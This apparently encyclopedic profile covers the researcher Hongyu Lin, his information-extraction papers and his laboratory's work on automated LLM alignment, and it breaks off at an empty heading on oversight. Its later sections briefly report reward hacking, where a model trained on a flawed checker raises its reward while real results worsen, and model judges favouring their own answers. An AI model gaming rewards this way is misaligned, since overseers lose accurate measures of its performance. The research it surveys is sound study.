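# Hongyu Lin: From Information Extraction to the Alignment of Large Language Models

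## Who is Hongyu Lin, and where does Lin work?

Hongyu Lin (林鸿宇) is a computer scientist at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing. He belongs to its Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, which studies natural language processing, or how computers handle human language. Most of his early papers, from 2017 to 2020, are about training neural networks to find names and events in text. The laboratory has since turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Since 2024, Lin has also worked on using little human labelling to train these models to behave as people intend. He is one of two corresponding authors of *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a survey of that field by Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024).

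### The field in plain words

Lin trained in information extraction, which turns free text into structured records. From the sentence "Chen left Siemens in March", a system should produce a record of a resignation, with Chen as the person, Siemens as the employer and March as the date. Researchers usually split the job into smaller tasks. Named entity recognition means finding mentions of people, organisations, places and other entities, and labelling each with its type. Event detection means finding the word that reports an event, called the trigger, and naming the type of event. The trigger here is "left", which is hard to classify because the same word can also mean a direction or "remaining".

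A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this stage of training, the model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering requests. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

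Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that first stage. Cao and colleagues describe two main kinds of data for it. The first is instructions paired with good responses, which the model learns to imitate in a process called instruction tuning. The second is preference data, which consists of a query, several possible responses, and a person's judgement of which responses are better. Developers can train the model on these judgements directly. They can also use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The original model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

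Alignment usually means making a model behave as people intend, for example by being helpful, honest and harmless. Cao and colleagues start from that meaning, but in a footnote they define their scope as "the post training process rather than steering the models". This wider definition matters for reading Lin's work because it includes methods that improve a model's mathematics by checking its answers, which the survey covers. Many people who worry about dangerous AI would consider them capability research.

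### Education, post and awards

Lin did his bachelor's degree at Xiamen University from 2011 to 2015, according to his staff profile at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. His first listed paper, from 2015, proposed a topic model for statistical machine translation, an older approach that chose translations by probabilities estimated from paired texts. Jinsong Su was the first of seven authors and Lin the fifth. The fourth was Xianpei Han of the Institute of Software, so Lin had a link to his future laboratory before he enrolled there.

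He went straight on to a doctorate at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he studied from September 2015 to July 2020. The academy runs the university, whose research students work in the academy's institutes. Le Sun supervised his thesis, *面向信息抽取的序列到组块神经网络架构* (2020), whose title translates roughly as "Sequence-to-chunk neural network architectures for information extraction". The institute's repository lists it under the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory.

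A May 2026 copy of Lin's university profile lists him as a master's supervisor and a 特聘岗位副研究员, an associate researcher on a special appointment. Associate researcher is a rank at Chinese research institutes, roughly equivalent to associate professor. The profile doesn't say when he was appointed, and its list of papers stops in 2024, so he may have been promoted since.

The profile lists three honours without dates. The President's Special Award of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the higher of two grades of a prize for the academy's graduate students, and about the best distinction a doctoral student there can get. The Chinese Information Processing Society of China gave Lin its outstanding doctoral dissertation award and a first prize in its science and technology award, which is named after the scientist Qian Weichang.

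Lin's public funding includes a youth grant and a key project from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and a project in category A of the academy's Strategic Priority programme. He has also received support from the Pinecone fund, which Baidu runs with the China Computer Federation, and from the Rhino-Bird fund of Tencent's WeChat. The profile doesn't separate the projects Lin led from those he only took part in, so the list shows who funds the work more reliably than it shows his seniority.

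### The laboratory and its people

The old-fashioned name "Chinese information processing" comes from a time when getting Chinese characters into and out of a computer was itself a research problem. Le Sun's patents reflect that period. One covers converting sounds into characters, which any phonetic keyboard needs, and others cover machine translation and web search. By 2000 the institute had a Chinese Information Processing Center, whose researchers were matching words between English and Chinese texts.

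Classic information extraction has nearly disappeared from Lin's recent papers. The page for *Hongyu Lin* in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists eleven papers from the first conferences of 2026. Their topics include agents that search the web or make slide presentations, a system for checking computer code at scale, and reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful but then reason their way to answering it. In a still newer paper, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) train search agents to keep reasoning well over long tasks.

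The alignment survey's front page lists ten of its thirteen authors as members of the laboratory, so the laboratory had at least ten people at the time. Six of those ten also listed the university as an affiliation, as students of the academy's institutes usually do.

Two senior researchers, Le Sun and Xianpei Han, are central to the group. Sun arrived at the institute as a postdoctoral researcher in 1998 and has been a full researcher since 2010, according to *孙乐*, Sun's entry in X-MOL, a Chinese directory of academics. Sun also helped translate Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook on language processing into Chinese. Han joined in 2010 after a doctorate at the academy's Institute of Automation. Han's early papers with Sun were on entity linking, the task of deciding which entry in a database a name in a text refers to. Han's X-MOL entry, *韩先培*, lists promotions from assistant researcher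 to associate researcher in 2012 and full researcher in 2018, which shows where Lin's own rank falls in the sequence.

Yaojie Lu is Lin's closest colleague in the record. The two have published together since 2018, when both worked on event detection, and Lu's interests have also shifted from information extraction to language models. In February 2024 Lu was a research associate in the laboratory, according to Lu's homepage, *Yaojie Lu (陆垚杰)*. Ben He is a frequent co-author from outside the laboratory, and the survey lists only the university as He's affiliation. Lin and He, with others, wrote a 2024 study of how text written by language models affects search engines, which won an Area Chair Award at the association's annual meeting.

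Boxi Cao, first author of the alignment survey, joined the laboratory as a doctoral student in September 2019, with Han and Sun as official supervisors, according to Cao's own page, *Boxi Cao 曹博希*. Lin is not one of the listed supervisors, but he co-wrote nearly every paper on the page, from a 2021 study of knowledge in language models to the alignment survey.

Alibaba is the most important corporate partner for Lin's alignment work. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu, who co-wrote the survey, worked there. Later papers were also co-written by Junyang Lin, who by July 2025 was technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, according to *Keynote II*, PolyU's notice for a talk in Hong Kong. These co-authors connect an academic group with people who train models at industrial scale. Baidu and Tencent are sponsors through the two funds listed on Hongyu Lin's profile.

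### Reading the author lists

Lin has published nearly everything jointly, so the order of names is the main evidence of what each person contributed. In this field the first author normally does most of the work and is usually a student, while senior researchers are listed towards the end. An asterisk often marks authors who contributed equally, and a dagger marks the corresponding author, who is responsible for the paper and, in Chinese laboratories, has often supervised it.

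Two papers show Lin first as a junior author and later as a senior one. *Sequence-to-Nuggets*, a 2019 paper on finding names nested inside other names, lists Hongyu Lin, Yaojie Lu, Xianpei Han and Le Sun, with a dagger beside Han's name. Lin, then a doctoral student, probably did most of the work under Han's guidance. The 2024 alignment survey lists Boxi Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu first, with asterisks, and Lin and Bowen Yu last, with daggers. The three junior authors did most of the writing, while Lin was responsible for the laboratory's side and Yu for Alibaba's.

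The publication list on Lin's university profile shows the same change. He is first author of seven papers between 2017 and 2020, and of none after that. Of the 42 papers listed for 2021 to 2024, he is a corresponding author on 21. He shares that role with Han on thirteen of these and holds it alone on only four, so he should not be seen as running a separate group. In practice, the role may involve guiding students. Lin is a corresponding author on several papers by Cao, a student whose official supervisors are other people, and he probably provided much of Cao's day-to-day guidance.

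Lin's name is in the middle of a long author list on most of the 2026 papers. That position is weak evidence of Lin's role in the work, and the Anthology's listings do not mark corresponding authors.

### Other people called Hongyu Lin

Other researchers share Lin's name, which makes their papers easy to confuse with Lin's. The *Hongyu Lin* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, opens with a warning that it is not one person's record. It mixes Lin's papers with others on evolutionary optimisation, fraud in parcel delivery and the design of a racing car. Six of the page's 2025 entries have a Hongyu Lin as first author, and all six are by namesakes.

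Another Hongyu Lin works at the same Institute of Software and the same university. *TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to adjust the settings of the Linux operating system, lists that researcher as first author. The email address there is hongyu2021@iscas.ac.cn, while the one on the alignment survey is hongyu@iscas.ac.cn. The co-authors also differ. The operating-system work is with Libo Zhang, Mingjie Xing and Yanjun Wu, while the Lin of the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory writes nearly everything with some combination of Sun, Han and Yaojie Lu.

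A search can also miss some of his papers. The Anthology lists a 2021 paper by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, *From Learning-to-Match to Learning-to-Discriminate*, under "Lin Hongyu", with the surname first, as in Chinese. Han and Sun are among its authors.

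## What did Lin's early work on information extraction find?

Lin's doctoral thesis, dated May 2020, is about networks that turn a sequence of words into chunks. The usual method at the time was sequence labelling, in which a network gives each word in a sentence one label, such as "person", "injury event" or "none". This works for "Henry was injured", where a single word reports the event. It fails when a chunk does not line up with the words, which is common in Chinese. It also fails when one name contains another, because some words would then need two labels. Lin had already published a method for each problem, and the thesis probably builds on both.

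Researchers score such systems by precision, the share of the items a system labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the real items it finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't get a high F1 score by labelling everything or almost nothing. The scores below date from 2018 to 2021, so they show how the methods compared then and don't reflect what systems can do now.

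### Event triggers that don't match words

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to split each sentence into words before a network can label them. In *Nugget Proposal Networks for Chinese Event Detection*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2018) counted how often these words match event triggers in two collections of texts whose events had been marked by annotators. About 15% of triggers in ACE2005 and about 25% in Rich ERE do not match a word exactly, and most of these are only part of a word. For example, 并购 is one word meaning "acquire and merge", but its first character indicates a merger and its second a transfer of ownership. A network that gives the word a single label must miss at least one of the two events.

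The opposite happens with 受了伤 ("was injured"). The program splits it into three one-character words, but the trigger is all three together. For each character in a sentence, Lin and colleagues' network chooses one of seven answers: the character is a trigger by itself; the first or second character of a two-character trigger; the first, second or third character of a three-character trigger; or not part of a trigger. More than 98.5% of the triggers in both collections have at most three characters. At 伤 ("injured"), the right answer is "third of three", which identifies all of 受了伤 as the trigger. A second part of the network then classifies the event as an injury.

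This design tolerates mistakes because the network tries to propose the whole trigger from each of its characters, and one correct proposal is enough. If the network wrongly predicts "no trigger" at 了, the proposal from 伤 still stands, whereas ordinary character-by-character labelling must get all three labels right. The network can also learn how Chinese triggers are built, since 挨了打 ("was beaten") has the same structure as 受了伤. It also uses the surrounding words, because single characters are ambiguous. For example, 杀 means "kill" in 枪杀 ("kill by shooting") but not in 杀青 ("completed").

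On ACE2005, the network scored an F1 of 64.8 for finding triggers and naming their types, against 63.2 for the best earlier system. On the Chinese test from the 2017 round of TAC KBP, a contest for extraction systems, it scored 52.2, against 50.6 for the contest's best entry. These gains are small, but in the contest data they came from the triggers the method was meant to handle, those that don't match a word exactly. On triggers inside a word, recall was 42.7%, compared with 23.3% for a word-based network. On triggers spanning several words, it was 26.6% compared with zero, though the network still missed nearly three quarters of them. On triggers that match a word exactly, its recall was slightly lower than the word-based network's, at 56.5% against 57.4%.

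### Names inside other names

In "the minister of the department of education", the whole phrase refers to a person and the last four words refer to an organisation. Such nesting is common, with 22% of the mentions in ACE2005 lying inside another mention. Some earlier systems handled nesting by testing nearly every possible stretch of words in a sentence, which is slow, and others used complicated sets of labels.

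Lin, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence-to-Nuggets*, used a fact about grammar instead. Nested names share words, but they do not share a head word, which is the main noun of the phrase. The head is "minister" for the person and "department" for the organisation, and each head is also a strong clue to the type. The method has two steps:

1. The network estimates, for every word, the probability that it is the head of a person's name, an organisation's name and so on, or of none. The words it picks are the anchors, here "minister" and "department".
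2. For each anchor, the network scores every word in the sentence as a possible left or right edge of the name, and takes the best of each. From "department" it should reach "the" and "education". From "minister" it should reach the first "the" and, again, "education".

The two names overlap without conflict because each has its own anchor. The method is also faster than testing every stretch of words, since a sentence has only a few anchors.

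Training was harder, because annotators had marked where names begin and end but not which word is the head. Lin and colleagues put each word in a "bag" with the other words that have the same innermost name. The example gives a person bag (the, minister, of) and an organisation bag (the, department, of, education). They assumed that each bag holds at least one anchor, and gave every word a weight:

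weight = (probability that the word anchors the bag's type ÷ highest such probability in the bag)^α

Training pushes a word towards the bag's type in proportion to its weight, and towards "not an anchor" in proportion to one minus that weight. Suppose the network currently gives "department" a probability of 0.6 of anchoring an organisation and "of" a probability of 0.03. With α set to 1, as in the paper's experiments, "department" gets a weight of 1 and "of" gets 0.05, so training pushes "of" almost entirely towards "not an anchor". Setting α to 0 makes every word in the bag an anchor, which lowered the scores markedly.

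The network reached an F1 of 74.9 on ACE2005 and 74.6 on the English test from TAC KBP 2017, against 74.5 and 72.8 for the best rivals. Lin and colleagues claim the best result on all three of their test sets, but in their own table a rival scored 75.1 on GENIA, a collection of biomedical texts, and their network scored 74.8. Most of the remaining difficulty was in finding the edges. The anchor step alone scored about 83 on each test set, so the second step lowered the score by about eight points. Long phrases and clauses after the noun caused most of these errors, because they put the right edge far from the anchor.

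### Making training serve the F-measure

Event detection is also difficult because triggers are rare, making up less than 2% of words in Rich ERE. Standard training counts every word equally, so a network can be right over 98% of the time by never reporting an event, even though its F1 score would be zero. Alignment has a similar problem when a reward model's score stands in for what people want.

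The usual remedies were to discard some of the irrelevant words, known as negative examples, or to multiply their influence by a constant found through trial and error. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Scaling for Sparse Detection in Information Extraction*, derived the weight from the F-measure itself. F1 is one case of this measure, whose general form is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

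The number β sets how many times as much recall matters as precision, and β = 1 gives F1. The same measure can be written in counts:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / (β²P + N − TN + PE + TP)

P is the number of triggers in the data, and N is the number of other words. TP is the number of triggers that the network labels correctly, and TN is the number of other words that it correctly rejects. PE is the number of triggers that it finds but assigns to the wrong type.

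Lin and colleagues then borrowed the idea of marginal utility from economics, meaning the benefit of one more unit of something. They calculated how fast the F-measure rises with each additional correct trigger, and how fast with each additional correct rejection. These are the partial derivatives of the formula with respect to TP and TN. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight of a negative example relative to a trigger:

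w = TP / (β²P + N − TN + PE)

In a text of 1,000 words with 20 triggers, and with β set to 1, the network might find 5 triggers early in training, all with the right type, and raise 10 false alarms. The weight is then 5 / (20 + 10), or about 0.17, and F1 is 28.6. One more correct trigger would raise F1 to 33.3, while one fewer false alarm would raise it only to 29.4, so finding triggers matters far more at this stage. Later the network finds 16 triggers and raises 4 false alarms. The weight rises to 16 / (20 + 4), or about 0.67, because false alarms matter more once the network finds most of the triggers.

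Networks train on small batches of examples, so the practical version estimates TP and TN for each batch by adding up the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. It ignores PE, which is small.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two standard networks in English and Chinese, with ten runs of each. For one of the networks, the average F1 in Chinese rose from 44.9 with ordinary training to 51.9 with the new method. A well-chosen constant weight reached 51.4, so most of the gain came from simply reducing the influence of negative examples. The English results were similar, at 44.4 with ordinary training, 47.1 with a constant and 47.6 with the new method. The method's clearer advantages were that results varied less from run to run and that nobody had to search for a constant, whose best value differed between networks and datasets.

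A year later, in *Cost-sensitive Regularization for Label Confusion-aware Event Detection*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2019) worked on the few pairs of labels that networks mix up most, such as two subtypes of the same broad kind of event.

### Recognising names or remembering them

By 2020, researchers were getting very good scores on standard name-recognition tests with BERT, a network that Google had trained on large amounts of raw text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on sentences with labelled names. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) asked whether this approach would work as well on open text, where the names include films, songs and books.

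They identified three features that make the standard tests easy. First, names follow patterns. Most people have a first name and a surname, and many place names end in a word like "Street". Second, many names in the test data also appear in the training data, including 58.4% of those in ACE2005. Third, the training data has many sentences showing the contexts in which names occur.

To remove the first feature, Lin and colleagues replaced every name in ACE2005 with a random string of words, always using the same string for the same name. "Putin" became "the united" throughout, so a network could memorise the name but could not recognise it by its form. To remove the second feature as well, they gave each occurrence its own string. One "Putin" became "the united" and another became "which girl", which left the rest of the sentence as the only clue. They trained and tested the same BERT-based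 network on each version, with these F1 scores:

| Version of the data | All types | People | Organisations | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 81.8 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Same random string for each name | 62.3 | 73.4 | 44.3 | 33.3 |
| New random string at each occurrence | 51.6 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 9.4 |

The first drop came mostly from names that were not in the training data. With the original names, precision was 83% on names the network had seen in training and 73% on new ones. With one random string per name, it was still 82% on seen names but only 38% on new ones. The network could memorise "the united" as a person's name almost as well as "Putin", but without the usual patterns it could no longer reliably recognise names it had not seen in training.

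Their second conclusion, that repeated names make a network worse at recognising new ones, is less secure. Precision on unseen names was 49% when every occurrence had a new string and 38% when each name kept the same one. Lin and colleagues infer that repetition encourages a network to memorise names and neglect context. But the two figures cover different sets of names, because almost the whole test set counts as unseen in the first case, including common names and pronouns, and only the rarer names do in the second. Easier contexts in the first set could explain part of the difference.

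For the third feature, they kept all the names but reduced the variety of sentences around them. Scores for people, organisations and political places such as countries stopped improving much once the network had about 30% of the original sentences, but a greater variety of names continued to help. Lin and colleagues suggest learning contexts from a moderate number of labelled sentences and taking names from other sources, such as gazetteers (ready-made lists of names). Lin's university profile lists a 2019 paper on a network that uses gazetteers in this way.

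Random strings are a harsher test than real names, so the study also includes a more realistic one, which uses Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books. The 5,000 training sentences covered only 27% of the names in the test. Precision fell from 87% on seen names to 67% on new ones, and recall fell from 86% to 71%. The gap was serious, but the system still found most of the new names. Wikipedia's style helped, because titles have capital letters and often follow a phrase like "in the film". Every test sentence also contained at least one title, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary text. In 2020, a high score on a standard test was therefore a poor guide to how well a system would handle unfamiliar titles.

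### Writing out the whole record

Each method above finds one piece of an event record. A complete record also needs the participants and their roles, and systems usually assembled it in several steps, so an early mistake could cause errors in later ones. In *Text2Event*, Yaojie Lu, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to write the entire record in a single step.

A slightly shortened version of their example is "The man returned to Los Angeles from Mexico following his capture by bounty hunters." The model should write:

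((Transport returned (Artifact The man) (Destination Los Angeles) (Origin Mexico)) (Arrest-Jail capture (Person The man) (Agent bounty hunters)))

In the dataset, "Artifact" means the person or thing that moves. The brackets show which participant belongs to which event, so a simple program can turn the line back into two records.

The model was T5, which Google had pretrained to turn one text into another. A model like this can write an event type that doesn't exist or leave a record unfinished, so Lu and colleagues restricted it to tokens that could validly come next. After "Transfer", for instance, it could write only "Ownership" or "Money", and it had to take triggers and participants from the sentence itself. Training required only sentences paired with finished records, which take less work to produce than a label for every word.

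On ACE2005, the model scored an F1 of 71.9 for triggers and 53.8 for participants. The leading system, OneIE, scored about three points higher on each, at 74.7 and 56.8, but it needed training data with word-by-word labels and separately marked entities, which the model did not. The model also transferred well to new types of event. Training first on the ten most common event types raised its trigger score on the other 23 from 69.0 to 72.7, while OneIE's did not improve.

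In another experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the names of event types and roles with meaningless symbols. The trigger score of a smaller version of the model fell from 69.6 to 55.5, and with only 5% of the training data it fell from 52.1 to 24.3. The model had been relying on what it had already learned about words like "arrest".

Extraction with large language models relies on the same kind of knowledge. A user can describe the wanted records in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model writes them out. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on this approach in *Large language models for generative information extraction*. Jia (2026), in *From BERT to T5*, compared a fine-tuned BERT that labels each word with a T5 model that generates its answers and has a few examples in its prompt. Some projects still take the older approach of training small, specialised models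 on their own labels. One of them, *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026), fine-tunes a model from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. The paper warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model forget what it learned before.

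## How did the laboratory move from extracting knowledge to aligning language models?

Information extraction mainly serves to fill databases with facts. If a language model has already learned those facts from its training text, users could ask the model instead. Fabio Petroni and colleagues raised this possibility in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They gave the language model BERT sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT's answers were about as accurate as those from a database that a standard extraction program had built from text known to contain the facts. Lin's laboratory tested whether BERT's correct answers came from stored facts, and later asked a similar question about the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

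### Do language models store facts or guess?

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected that BERT was guessing from the wording of the sentence. Petroni's LAMA test makes guessing easy because a few answers come up again and again. On average, the five most common answers for a type of fact, such as place of birth, cover 48% of the questions. Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 types of fact but uses every answer equally often. Its five most common answers cover less than 8% of the questions.

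BERT's answers barely changed between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Its five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, while its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Part of that fall could be because an even spread of answers includes more obscure places, which BERT had probably read less about. But a model that was recalling facts would not keep giving the same few answers.

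The next test also removed the person's name, leaving "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the types of fact, BERT's predictions still correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the name was included. Other researchers had been searching for prompts that got better answers from BERT, and this bias explains some of their success. For the city a person worked in, replacing "x used to work in y" with "x was born in y" raised precision on LAMA from 11% to 40%. The new prompt is about birthplace, but the cities BERT associates with it happen to match the test's answers.

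Cao and colleagues also examined two common ways of helping a model. Putting ten solved examples before the question raised precision from 30.4% to 36.2%, mainly because the examples showed what type of answer to give, such as a city. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer rose in BERT's ranking in 33% of cases and fell in 31%, so the examples hardly helped BERT choose between them. Adding a paragraph of background text raised precision from 35% to 64% when the paragraph contained the answer, but lowered precision slightly when it didn't.

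The method resembles that of Lin's 2020 study of name recognition, which also removed a regularity from the test data to see how much of the score remained. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists the work by Cao and colleagues among several studies of such shortcuts, and traces models' predictions to patterns in their training data. Cao and colleagues tested only BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa. They left models that generate text, such as GPT-3, for later work, so the low scores they reported don't indicate how much factual knowledge a current chatbot has.

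### What instruction tuning teaches

By 2024, the laboratory was studying generative models, and the question had moved to instruction tuning. Companies were using it to make medical or legal chatbots, hoping the model would learn the facts in the training examples. But the model might learn only how to respond, and answer with facts it already had. Ordinary training data mixes the two effects. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), with Lin as corresponding author, found a way to separate them in *Learning or Self-aligning?*

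They took multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and four models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral-7B. Before any tuning, they put each question to each model with a few solved examples in the prompt, and treated its choice as what the model already "knew". They then built three training sets of equal size for each model:

- The harmonious set had questions that the model already answered correctly, with the correct answers.
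- The incompatible set had questions that the model got wrong, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set had the same questions as the incompatible set, but with the model's own wrong answers marked as correct.

Only the incompatible set contained correct facts that were new to the model, yet training on it gave the worst results. Models trained on the harmonious set scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher on average, depending on whether the test questions came from the same dataset, the same subject or other subjects. That comparison alone proves little because the harmonious questions may have been easier. The self-aligning set is better evidence because it used the same questions as the incompatible set. Models trained on its false answers still scored 5 to 10 points higher on average than models trained on the true ones, and did better in 45 of 48 comparisons.

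In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the facts needed for each incompatible question and added them to the question, so that the model could learn to use the facts without having to memorise them. Average accuracy across three of the models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

Models usually did better when trained on a mixture of the incompatible and self-aligning sets than on either set alone. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that training only on the self-aligning set, which matches the model's own answers, makes the model overconfident. Its probabilities concentrate on one option, while the original model spread them more evenly, so even this training changes the model's knowledge.

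They therefore measured how closely each tuned model's ranking of the options matched the original model's, and compared this with the tuned model's test score. After allowing for the original model's score, the correlation was about 0.8 for Mistral-7B and between 0.56 and 0.87 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it was only 0.19 to 0.27 and not statistically significant. Ren and colleagues call consistency before and after tuning the "essence" of effective instruction tuning. That claim is too strong, because one of the three models didn't clearly show the correlation and the study was limited to multiple-choice questions. A safer, practical conclusion is that correcting a model's factual errors through instruction tuning can damage its other answers.

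The study also gave the laboratory a reason to think that alignment could need less human help. If tuning mostly brings out knowledge already in the model, whoever supplies the training examples need not know more than the model. Ren and colleagues write that their conclusion "proves" that a weak model can guide a stronger one. They never trained a strong model on a weak one's answers, so their results make the idea plausible but don't prove it.

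### The case for automated alignment

The alignment survey appeared in June 2024 and was later revised. In it, Cao and colleagues argue that human labelling will first become too expensive and later become unreliable. Models already write better training examples than ordinary annotators in many respects, so developers have to hire experts, whose examples also add less and less. Later, people will no longer be able to tell which of two answers is better, so their preferences would stop reflecting what they need. Automated alignment is meant to replace most of this labelling, and Cao and colleagues sort its methods by where the training signal comes from.

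Some alignment methods rely on **the model's own properties**, which the survey calls inductive bias. Suppose a model solves a maths problem twenty times, reaches 42 in twelve attempts and gives scattered answers in the rest. The majority answer is more likely to be right than any single attempt, so developers can train the model on the twelve solutions that ended in 42 without anyone having to mark them. The method depends on calibration, meaning that the answers a model gives most often are more likely to be correct. Cao and colleagues warn that alignment training tends to damage calibration, which could spoil later rounds.

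A model can be aligned by training it to imitate another model, usually a stronger one. In one example, GPT-4 answered a public set of instructions and researchers trained a smaller model on its answers. The teacher's ability limits how far this can go. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model teaches a stronger one, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than they are. In the best-known experiment, by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at about the level of GPT-2. An extra term in training reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

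Some feedback comes from other models, including reward models and verifiers. Verifiers judge whether a solution is correct. If a solution contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out, a verifier that checks only the final answer would approve it, while one that checks each step should catch the errors. Step-by-step verifiers are hard to train because a person or another program has to label the steps.

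**Feedback from the environment.** CodeRL tests the programs that a model writes and uses the results to train a second network, a critic, which guides the model's reinforcement learning. Other environments in the survey include simulated societies, robots' surroundings and public consultations on the principles an AI should follow. Cao and colleagues called environment feedback an "essential supplement" to the other sources and said it urgently needed more research.

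In the survey, Cao and colleagues then discuss three things that researchers did not understand, including what alignment training changes inside a model. Most of the evidence supported Ren and colleagues' view that it changes behaviour more than knowledge. For example, when researchers compared a model's word probabilities before and after alignment, the differences were mostly in stylistic words. But Cao and colleagues also cite studies in which tuning on a specialist subject improved performance in that subject, and they leave open what happens in mathematics and coding.

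Another question was why a model's feedback on its own answers should improve them. Some studies found that models can criticise an answer using knowledge they fail to use when writing one. Others found that the ability to give feedback improves as models get better at following instructions. But Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after correcting themselves, because they couldn't tell whether their reasoning was right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other, but that models acting as judges could favour longer answers, their own answers, or answers in a particular position. Cao and colleagues leave the dispute open, observing that revision helps only if a model corrects more answers than it spoils, and that nobody had worked out when to expect this.

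The last puzzle was why weak-to-strong training works. The usual explanation was that large models generalise well from limited guidance. In one project, a model generated its own alignment data from only 16 written rules, and in others, training on easy problems helped with hard ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why current models generalise so much better than earlier ones, or what the limits of this ability are.

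### How the argument has held up

The expected move away from human labels has gone furthest where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades the model's answers instead of a reward model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says the method rose because human preferences are expensive, the same reason the survey gave for automation. The survey covered the components of this method, but it described environment feedback as a supplement and so underestimated how important they would become.

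Researchers disagree about how much such training adds to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when k was large. This suggests that training had made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that the questions models could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they had become able to solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that, over many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better at every k. These results concern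 the training methods of 2025 and don't set a limit for later ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a planned sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems it originally couldn't, since in ordinary training a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Checked rewards depend on the quality of the checker. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes simple right-or-wrong rewards as resistant to cheating, but training with a flawed checker can raise the reward while the real result gets worse, a problem known as reward hacking. For tasks with no mechanical check, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, reports a "reliability cliff", where agreement between the reward and the truth drops sharply. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measured the effect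 of weak grading on one such task, writing plans for alignment experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only 39% as much when trained on a weak grader's scores as when trained on an expert model's scores. In a second setting, with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figure was 8%. Good judgement is therefore still scarce for the tasks on which replacing people was the survey's main aim.

The dispute over self-feedback now has a clearer answer, at least for methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that these methods all sharpen the model's existing preferences. In the example above, training would push the model from answering 42 in twelve of twenty attempts towards answering it in all twenty. That helps if 42 is right, but if it is wrong, training removes the attempts that had found the correct answer. *When Does Exploration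 Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reviews several studies in which models collapsed towards their initial majority answer. It also warns that apparent successes of self-feedback need checking on other models, because even random rewards improved one popular model, Qwen2.5-Math. The survey's warning about calibration and Ren and colleagues' finding about overconfidence had both suggested that self-feedback could reinforce a model's errors.

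Research on weak-to-strong training continues, and papers such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still cite the survey. Later work has made training a strong model directly on a weak model's outputs look less promising. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) notes that this can make the strong model worse. According to *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the strong model's performance drifts towards the weak model's unless something constrains the training. One remedy, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), is to use the weak model's outputs only for questions the strong model can't already answer.

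### Oversight and AI systems that do alignment research

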